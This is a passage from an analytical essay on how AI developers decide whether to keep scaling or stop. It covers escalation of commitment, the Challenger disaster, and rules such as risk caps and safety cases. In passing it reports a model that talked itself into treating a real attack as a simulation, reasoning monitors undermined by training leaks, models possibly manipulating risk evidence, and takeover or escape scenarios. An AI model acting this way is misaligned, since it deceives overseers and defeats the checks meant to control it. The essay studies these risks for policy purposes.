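Adner and Levinthal's remedy is to fix the limits and stopping criteria at the start, while accepting that the company will waste some of what it discovers along the way. Critics replied that better management could solve the problem. Adner and Levinthal answered in *Real options and real tradeoffs* (2004) that better management cannot remove the trade-off between stopping efficiently and pursuing unexpected discoveries.

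*Optionality and Selectiveness in Innovation* (Klingebiel and Rammer, 2021) found that firms that drop product ideas during development run more projects, and more varied ones, than firms that don't. Firms that drop ideas also tend to fund projects in stages, employ managers to oversee the whole portfolio, and reward people for ending projects efficiently. This suggests that Google, which has many other businesses, should find it easier to abandon a line of frontier research than Anthropic or OpenAI would.

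Alignment research is open-ended, like the projects Adner and Levinthal describe, so a developer that justifies building its next model as a way to learn should be able to name a result that would make it stop.

### How Challenger's risk became acceptable

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan found that NASA's managers had largely followed the agency's rules, and that over several years they and their engineers had come to accept a growing danger as normal, which she called the normalisation of deviance. Many people had instead concluded that the managers knowingly risked the crew's lives to keep to a schedule.

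Rubber O-rings kept hot gas from escaping through the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets. The gas was not supposed to damage the rings, but on the second shuttle flight, in 1981, it eroded one of them. Engineers investigated, calculated that a ring could lose more material than this and still seal, and judged the risk acceptable. When more damage appeared on later flights, they compared it with the damage they had already accepted. In 1985 they found that gas had burned through one ring and damaged its backup. NASA then placed a formal constraint on further launches, but waived it for every flight that followed.

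The shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew, and each safe return made the damage look less serious. But this record was much weaker evidence of safety than it seemed. If each flight had a 1% chance of disaster, 24 safe flights in a row would happen 79% of the time, and if the chance was 4%, they would still happen 38% of the time. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the accident, objected that erosion was a clue that something was wrong and that no one could infer safety from it.

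On the night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, recommended waiting until the temperature reached 53°F (12°C), the coldest at which a shuttle had flown. NASA's managers challenged their evidence, and Thiokol's managers withdrew the recommendation. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, testified that they had to prove the launch was unsafe, when they normally had to prove it was safe.

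The managers had some grounds for doubt, because gas had also leaked past the rings on one of the warmest flights. But the engineers' charts left out the flights without damage, and nobody compared all the flights by temperature before the launch. That comparison would have shown ring damage on all four flights below 65°F, but on only three of about twenty warmer ones.

Something similar happened at OpenAI before July, when staff saw early signs of trouble, nothing terrible followed, and the tests went on. Frontier developers have far shorter records than NASA had. If each of six generations of models carried a 10% chance of catastrophe, there would still be a 53% chance that all six passed safely. A developer's clean record is also weak evidence that a much more capable model will be safe, just as warm launches were weak evidence that a cold one would be.

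### Five signs to look for

Outsiders can't read an executive's motives, but they can often answer these questions from published policies, test results and testimony:

1. Did the developer write down what would make it stop before it saw the result?
2. After a warning, did it start to demand more proof of danger, or accept less proof of safety?
3. Did its reason for continuing change while its conclusion stayed the same?
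4. Do the people who decide stand to lose by stopping?
5. Could what the developer learns by continuing change its decision?

No single answer is decisive, because a company can have good reasons to revise a rule, and someone with a fortune at stake can still be right. The answers are stronger evidence when several of them support the same conclusion.

### Stopping conditions and standards of proof

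OpenAI's response to Astra is the best example of a condition written in advance. The company had published its Critical level sixteen months before the tests, and it paused some training when it could not rule that level out. In 2025, Anthropic similarly applied stricter safeguards without proof that its new model was dangerous. Both companies treated uncertainty as a reason for caution, as NASA's normal procedure required.

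Anthropic's later conduct suggests escalation of commitment. It removed its pause clause as its models approached the next thresholds, though not as a sudden reaction to one test. Its new promises depend on evidence about rivals that it may not have. Its current delay ends in January if the company is satisfied with its progress, so it can decide afterwards what counts as satisfactory.

A company that corrects its rules honestly should sometimes make them stricter and sometimes looser. The three revisions Anthropic made before it activated its stricter safeguards all loosened something. If either direction were equally likely, three loosenings in a row would happen by chance one time in eight, so the pattern is some reason for suspicion but far from proof. Anthropic has since tightened some rules, for example by letting its Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews.

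OpenAI's record is mixed too. In June its staff let a suspicious test continue because no danger had been proven, which is the standard Boisjoly described. In August the company applied the opposite standard. Google DeepMind and OpenAI both made some safeguards depend on what rivals do in early 2025, but those changes are weak evidence of escalation because no warning as public as this year's came just before them.

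An early, precise condition is not enough by itself, as xAI's lenient limit on lying shows.

### Changing reasons

Rotblat's colleagues on the Manhattan Project kept working after Germany had dropped out of the race to build an atomic bomb. They are the clearest case of people sticking to a conclusion after their reason for it had changed.

Developers have also changed their reasons. Several other companies now work at the frontier, so keeping Google from getting there first, which was Altman's original goal, no longer requires OpenAI to be there too, but OpenAI has continued. Anthropic has moved from a promise about absolute risk to a defence based on marginal risk. Musk called a pause unrealistic when he presented xAI, but this September he agreed with Amodei, which weakened his original reason and did not commit his company to anything.

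Reasons should change when the facts do. Models have become more useful for safety research since 2023, and the US government did turn towards competitiveness. The developers' conclusions have also changed somewhat, since OpenAI paused some training in August and Anthropic delayed its next model in November. Anthropic's present reason is more credible because the company has said it would be undermined if other frontier developers verifiably slowed down.

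### What the decision-makers would lose

Nearly everyone who could stop a frontier developer would lose by doing so. Founders and senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic hold shares whose value depends on further growth. Google and Meta would lose less by stopping, but their leaders have still staked their reputations on AI.

This sign appears at every company, so it is little help in telling which of them is escalating. It is more useful for deciding whom to believe, and it is a reason to trust insiders' warnings, such as Pachocki's and Hubinger's, over their employers' assurances.

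One remedy is to have someone other than the original decision-maker make the later decision. Barton, Duchon and Dunegan tested this in a working organisation and found conditional support for it. Among the developers, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee comes closest to this. Accountability alone may do less. An experiment in *Deescalation strategies* suggested that holding people accountable for their decisions reduces escalation, but a later team failed to reproduce the effect.

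### Whether the answer could change the decision

A developer that says it keeps scaling to learn should be able to point to a finding that changed its plans. OpenAI can point to Astra, and Anthropic to its ASL-3 safeguards.

Under several developers' policies, a finding of danger may not stop development. Anthropic's policy allows it to proceed despite a finding of high absolute risk, and Meta's promise to stop may not apply if rival models are equally dangerous. Google DeepMind's managers can refuse to approve a model's release, but that doesn't commit the company to stop training. Such findings may still help governments and other researchers, but a developer can't justify continuing by what it will learn unless it would act on the findings.

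The timing of a study also matters, as Anthropic's biological weapons trial showed. If studies always finish after the decisions they were meant to inform, continuing to scale has produced no useful information, however good the studies are.

### When outsiders bear the loss

In Staw's experiment and in most of the business cases, a company that persists too long mainly harms itself. Its shareholders lose money and its managers may lose their jobs. But a catastrophe caused by AI would mostly harm people who never invested in the company.

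The trial described earlier shows how much this changes. Suppose outsiders bear nine tenths of the $100 million loss from launching a failure, and the company keeps all the gains. If the company never drops a failure, the results are:

- For the company: 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 10 − 10 = +$24 million.
- For everyone together: 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 100 − 10 = −$30 million.

A developer's executives could ignore sunk costs, estimate every probability correctly and still continue because it profits the company, even if it leaves society worse off. Outsiders might share the gains, as Bostrom expects if superintelligence cures disease, and that would narrow the gap between the company's benefit and society's or even reverse it. But the developer has no commercial reason to weigh outsiders' gains against their losses.

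Escalation makes this problem worse, because an overconfident company also underestimates the part of the loss that it would bear itself. If it corrected that estimate, it would still not count the nine tenths that others would bear. A developer could therefore do well on all five signs and still impose a risk that the public would refuse.

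## Which rule should decide between continuing and stopping

Even a developer that avoids every bias needs a rule for how much risk it may impose on other people. The five main proposals are to keep the developer's absolute risk below a ceiling, to avoid adding to the risk its rivals already create, to continue whenever the benefits exceed the costs, to make a convincing written case for safety before each step, and to hold back only if its rivals do. In a race, these rules can lead to opposite decisions about the same warning.

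### A ceiling on absolute risk

Under a ceiling, a developer stops when its own risk is too high, whatever its rivals are doing. Of the five rules, only this one gives the public a limit it can know in advance. But a ceiling slows only the developers that accept it, so if a careful developer stops and careless ones continue, the total risk may rise.

Few AI companies express their ceilings as probabilities. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) explains that they mostly use capability thresholds to stand in for the likelihood and severity of harm. A company can then stay under its ceiling by moving the threshold. Anthropic's threshold for novel biological weapons used to cover models that could "significantly help" someone make them. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, it now covers only models that can "functionally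 substitute" for scarce experts. Anthropic says that its models may significantly help people make these weapons but do not meet the new threshold.

The company made the change to track the danger better, and it may have succeeded. But Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects that when a model crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, companies will reword the threshold. He also expects that if a model is obviously dangerous but hasn't technically crossed a threshold, they will act as if it had. If he is right, the decision will in practice depend on the company's judgement at the time.

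A probability is harder to reword, but it can be extremely uncertain. Mowshowitz goes through the figures in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. The company put the chance that a given group tries to develop a novel biological weapon at 1% to 10%, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1% to 10%, and the chance that somebody then releases the weapon within a decade at 5% to 20%. Multiplying these gives a risk of between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for each group. The top of that range is 400 times the bottom, and if the ceiling fell anywhere in between, the developer could not tell whether the risk exceeded it.

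### A cap of 1% a month

The AI Futures Project's proposed risk cap is the most detailed plan for a numerical ceiling. The regulator would take a weighted average of the outside assessors' estimates, using the same weights for every company.

Gan took the 18-month race and its 75% risk from the project's worked example, in which the catastrophe is an irreversible AI takeover. The project supposes that a risk cap could reduce the 75% to around 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. With three frontier companies, that works out at an average of roughly 1% per company per month. The arithmetic is easy to check:

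- Three companies at 1% a month for 18 months: 1 − 0.99⁵⁴ = 42%.

The project admits that this limit is "enormously high" and compares it with the standard of the Federal Aviation Administration, which allows at most a 1 in 1 billion chance of a catastrophic failure per aircraft flight-hour. If 10,000 airliners were in the air at all times, that standard would allow one such failure about every 11 years. At 1% a month, a single AI company would cause an existential catastrophe after about eight years on average, and three companies after less than three. The project thinks that keeping the risk even this low might be extremely difficult when AI is improving so fast, and it doesn't defend 1% as acceptable.

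One objection is that nobody can estimate such risks well. Aircraft engineers can test parts until they break and study a century of accidents, whereas *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) points out that AI catastrophes are rare, depend on context and come with little empirical evidence. The assessors would also have to agree on what counts as a takeover. The project prefers an early sign, such as a chief executive who can no longer switch off the company's own data centre, because governments might have lost the power to intervene by the time of a late one, such as a billion deaths.

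Averaging creates another problem, because companies would gain most by discrediting whichever assessor is most worried. If three assessors with equal weights put a company's monthly risk at 0.1%, 1% and 10%, the average is 3.7% and the company must stop. If it gets the most pessimistic assessor removed, the average falls to 0.55% and it is allowed to continue.

A monthly cap also lets risk build up over time. If regulation stretched the 18 months to 30, three companies running at the cap throughout would create a total risk of 60%. A limit on total risk for the whole period would avoid this. Even this ceiling depends partly on rivals, because the project would set its target according to what the United States could achieve alone and relax it if China sped up.

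These are good reasons not to base the decision on a number alone. The project thought in the summer that a well-run cap would be ideal, but it conceded that a cap would take more preparation than its other options and might be hard to run competently. But leaving out the numbers doesn't remove the uncertainty. After the summer's incidents, Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". Outsiders can't tell whether that means its estimate of the risk doubled or rose a hundredfold.

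### Adding no marginal risk

A rule that only forbids developers from adding risk would nearly always allow them to continue in a race. Suppose the world faces a 20% risk of catastrophe as long as at least one of three equally dangerous developers continues. Each adds no risk by continuing, because the other two would create the same 20% without it. The rule therefore allows all three to continue, even though the risk would disappear if they all stopped.

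In practice, companies that use this rule tend to allow themselves a small increase, and then the total climbs. Suppose the most dangerous existing model carries a 2% risk, and each developer may exceed the current maximum by one percentage point. Every new model raises the baseline for the next. Once each of the three developers has released four models, the risk is:

- 2 + (3 × 4 × 1) = 14%.

No developer has broken the rule. Williams and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic. In October 2025, they found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks took competitors' models into account in this way.

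A developer might defend weakening its safeguards by saying that a rival has already done so. This reasoning has been compared to the defence of asbestos companies. In the comparison, a worker has spent time in five mines, and exposure at any two would have been enough to cause cancer. Each mine's owner can say that the worker would have become ill anyway, but some courts would still hold every owner liable. The developer's argument may therefore fail in court too.

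The rule works best for misuse, since a terrorist who can already get help from one model may gain little from a second. This holds only if the terrorist knows about the first model and can easily switch to it, and if using both models together offers no advantage. The rule works much less well for loss of control, because if two models each have an independent 1% chance of escaping control, the second nearly doubles the risk.

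A developer can manipulate the rule by choosing a convenient baseline. The same model may add little risk compared with last month's models and a lot compared with those of 2023. A company can also divide one large advance into several small releases. Even an honest developer would struggle to apply the rule, because it has to judge the capabilities and safeguards of its rivals' models, and rivals keep much of this secret. Evaluators with access to several companies could make the comparison more fairly.

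European transport regulators use a better version of the rule, which requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as the state of the art. If AI regulators did the same, developers would have to match their safest rival instead of their most dangerous one.

### Benefits that exceed the costs

A cost-benefit rule lets a developer take a large risk if the expected benefits are even larger. It is the most flexible of the five rules and, in principle, the most complete, since it covers lives saved as well as lives endangered, but it is also the most prone to wishful thinking.

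Anthropic applied this rule in its February 2026 risk report and concluded that its development so far passed "a societal cost-benefit test". It rated the direct risks as low. The benefits included making safety practices cheap enough for rivals to copy, advising policymakers, and giving non-profits discounts of 70% to 75%. The company acknowledged that it might be speeding up less careful developers, but called this hard to analyse and treated it as a caveat. It did not quantify the benefits or the costs in its conclusion.

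That caveat could be the largest downside, so setting it aside because it is hard to measure makes the test much easier to pass. The list of benefits is also a poor guide to whether Anthropic should pause, because a company that stopped training stronger models for six months could still advise policymakers and discount its existing models. The test should compare continuing with the best available form of restraint, not with losing a place at the frontier.

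Anthropic reached the same conclusion in August. Mowshowitz responded, "They would think that", though he sees both sides. Nobody can expect a company to be objective about whether the world benefits from its existence. To its credit, Anthropic wrote in February that it doesn't see its position at the frontier as worth preserving "at all costs".

### A written case for safety

Other people would require a developer to show that each major step is safe enough before taking it. This reverses the burden of proof, so uncertainty counts against continuing. In a race, a developer that can't show this has to wait while its rivals go ahead, as it would under a ceiling.

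Anthropic recommends that all AI developers make a "strong argument" that models with wide access to sensitive systems won't carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe substantially more likely. Such an argument is more useful than a probability alone, because reviewers can look for its weakest step.

But a written case can look thorough with very little evidence behind it. In February, Anthropic argued that its models posed little risk of automating research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out that the models were already too capable for most of the relevant tests, so the argument depended mainly on a survey of 16 employees. A developer can also choose which dangers to argue against. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic's August case concentrated on eight ways a model might deliberately cause harm, when much of what went wrong at OpenAI in the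 summer was a side effect of what the agents were trying to do.

Some evidence also loses its value without anyone noticing. Developers often check for bad intentions by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. This works only if training doesn't reward the model for reasoning that merely looks good. Anthropic disclosed in August that it had accidentally let the written reasoning influence the training signal in several models, including in 5.1% of training episodes for Mythos Preview. It had believed it had removed almost all such leaks before it found more.

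The models themselves may be the hardest problem. MIRI's *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* argues that the companies' 2025 frameworks fell short of what mature industries expect, even though the worst accidents in those industries are far smaller than extinction and the systems being assessed can't subvert the assessment. A letter from Rep. Casar's office quotes Anthropic's account of one of its own incidents, in which Mythos 5 correctly recognised that publishing a software package would be a real attack if its environment were real, then convinced itself that it was still in a simulation. A safety case that relied on the model to recognise danger would have been wrong, even though the model did so at first.

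Anthropic accepts that once AI does much of the risk assessment, developers should suspect that models have manipulated the evidence. It also writes that third parties with authority over every frontier developer would be the best judges of these arguments.

### Restraint that depends on rivals

Anthropic's promises to delay under certain competitive conditions are the clearest example of restraint that depends on what rivals do. Such a rule lets all developers continue while they are racing, but it can help sustain a slowdown once they have begun one, because each knows that speeding up would release the others from their promises.

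*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants chose between safe development and a faster, unsafe kind. They responded to their opponent's earlier choices, and those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe kind. Real executives have advisers and far more at stake, but the result is a reason to worry about developers that are behind. They may see a leader's restraint as a chance to catch up instead of being reassured by it.

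A developer can evade this rule by saying it doesn't know enough about its rivals, which will often be true. The AI Futures Project suggests that if every company trusted the same risk assessments, they could slow down in small steps, with each company matching the previous one's reduction. It warns that one company could still cause all of them to resume racing.

### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20% if a developer continues, 25% if it stops and its rivals carry on, and 5% if its stop spreads to them. Let q now stand for the chance that the rivals carry on. Stopping leads to an average risk of 25q + 5(1 − q), which is lower than 20% when:

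- q < (20 − 5) ÷ (25 − 5) = 0.75.

If the developer cares only about avoiding catastrophe, it should therefore stop unless it is at least 75% sure that its rivals will carry on. The five rules differ widely on this case.

| Rule | What the developer should do |
|---|---|
| A ceiling of 1% in total | Stop, even if its rivals are certain to carry on and the risk rises to 25% |
| No marginal risk, assuming rivals carry on | Continue, because 20% is less than 25% |
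| Benefits exceed costs | Stop if q is low enough, depending on the benefits |
| A written case for safety | Stop until it can show that the risk is far below 20% |
| Restraint that depends on rivals | Continue until the rivals hold back |

The 20% depends on the developer's view of its own safety. With the other numbers unchanged, the limit on q moves as follows:

| True risk if the developer continues | How much safer it is than its rivals | Stopping lowers risk if q is below |
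|---|---|---|
| 15% | 10 points | 0.50 |
| 20% | 5 points | 0.75 |
| 24% | 1 point | 0.95 |
| 25% | No safer | 1 |

Each percentage point by which a developer overestimates its own safety shifts the limit by five points. A developer that believes its risk is 20% when it is actually 24%, and puts q at 0.85, will continue when it should stop. If it is no safer than its rivals, stopping lowers the risk at any q below 1. The case for continuing in this example therefore depends entirely on the developer's claim to be safer than its rivals, which it has strong reasons to exaggerate and few ways to check. Williams and colleagues expect companies to overrate their own safeguards and underrate their competitors'.

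The calculation so far ignores the benefits of AI. Let b be the value of the benefits that people lose if everyone stops, measured in percentage points of catastrophe risk. If the rivals carry on, people get most of those benefits from them anyway, so b matters mainly when the stop spreads. Stopping is then better when:

- q < (15 − b) ÷ (20 − b).

In Bostrom's timing model, a year's delay at a risk of 20% is about as bad for people alive today as 2 more percentage points of risk. If b, the lost benefits measured in these points, is 2, the limit falls only from 0.75 to 0.72. If b were 10, the limit would fall to 0.50, and at 15 the developer should continue whatever its rivals do. But if the developer's true risk is 24%, the limit is still 0.90 when b is 10. In this example, an honest estimate of how safe the developer is matters more than a fairly large disagreement about the benefits.

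The developer's own profits don't belong in b. They matter to its shareholders, but the question is whether everyone else should bear the risk.

### Who should decide

Executives have the best claim to make urgent decisions because they know more about their models than outsiders do and can halt a training run within minutes. They are much less suited to deciding what their own rules mean. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes a dispute in which OpenAI defended a release by calling the wording of its safety framework "ambiguous". OpenAI said its safeguards against misalignment applied only to models that could also act alone over long periods, an ability it had no robust way to test. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, concluded that the wording was clear. No independent body could settle the dispute before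 the release.

A board can overrule or replace executives, and its members' careers need not depend on the next model. But boards rely on executives for information and often hear about decisions late. Anthropic's executives normally send a risk report to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust only after approving it. When the company commissions an outside review, the reviewers have 30 days to comment, so the board may act before they finish. Anthropic says it will try to have the reviewers finish first. The Next Web reports that the trust had not used its own power to request an outside review of the August report.

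Outside evaluators are better placed than a developer to judge its safety case, particularly if they have access to several companies and don't need the developer's goodwill to stay in business. Their expertise doesn't entitle them to decide how much danger the public should accept, though. An engineer can estimate the chance that a dam will burst, but the people who live below it should have a say in whether that chance is low enough.

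That is the strongest argument for involving governments. They can also bind every developer in their territory, which reduces each one's fear that its rivals will carry on. An agreement among the companies would be a poor substitute, because in Gan's model even the common rule that is best for all three developers leaves out their customers' gains and everyone else's losses. Anthropic's own policy proposal says that transparency alone is "not sufficient" for advanced AI, which is hard to reconcile with leaving the final decision to the companies.

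Governments have serious weaknesses too. They act slowly, lack technical staff and can't control developers abroad. They may also use safety rules against companies they dislike, which is a reasonable fear given how the Trump administration treated Anthropic after their dispute over military use.

Dividing the decision would avoid the worst of these problems. Legislators could set the acceptable level of risk, and independent evaluators could judge whether a developer's safety case meets it. Executives, the board and the evaluators could each have the power to halt a training run, but none should be able to restart it alone. Aviation works in much the same way. A captain can refuse to take off, but an airline can't return a grounded type of aircraft to service without the regulator's approval. A developer's board could adopt part of this system without waiting for a law, by requiring an outside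 evaluator's agreement before executives resume any run they halted for safety reasons.
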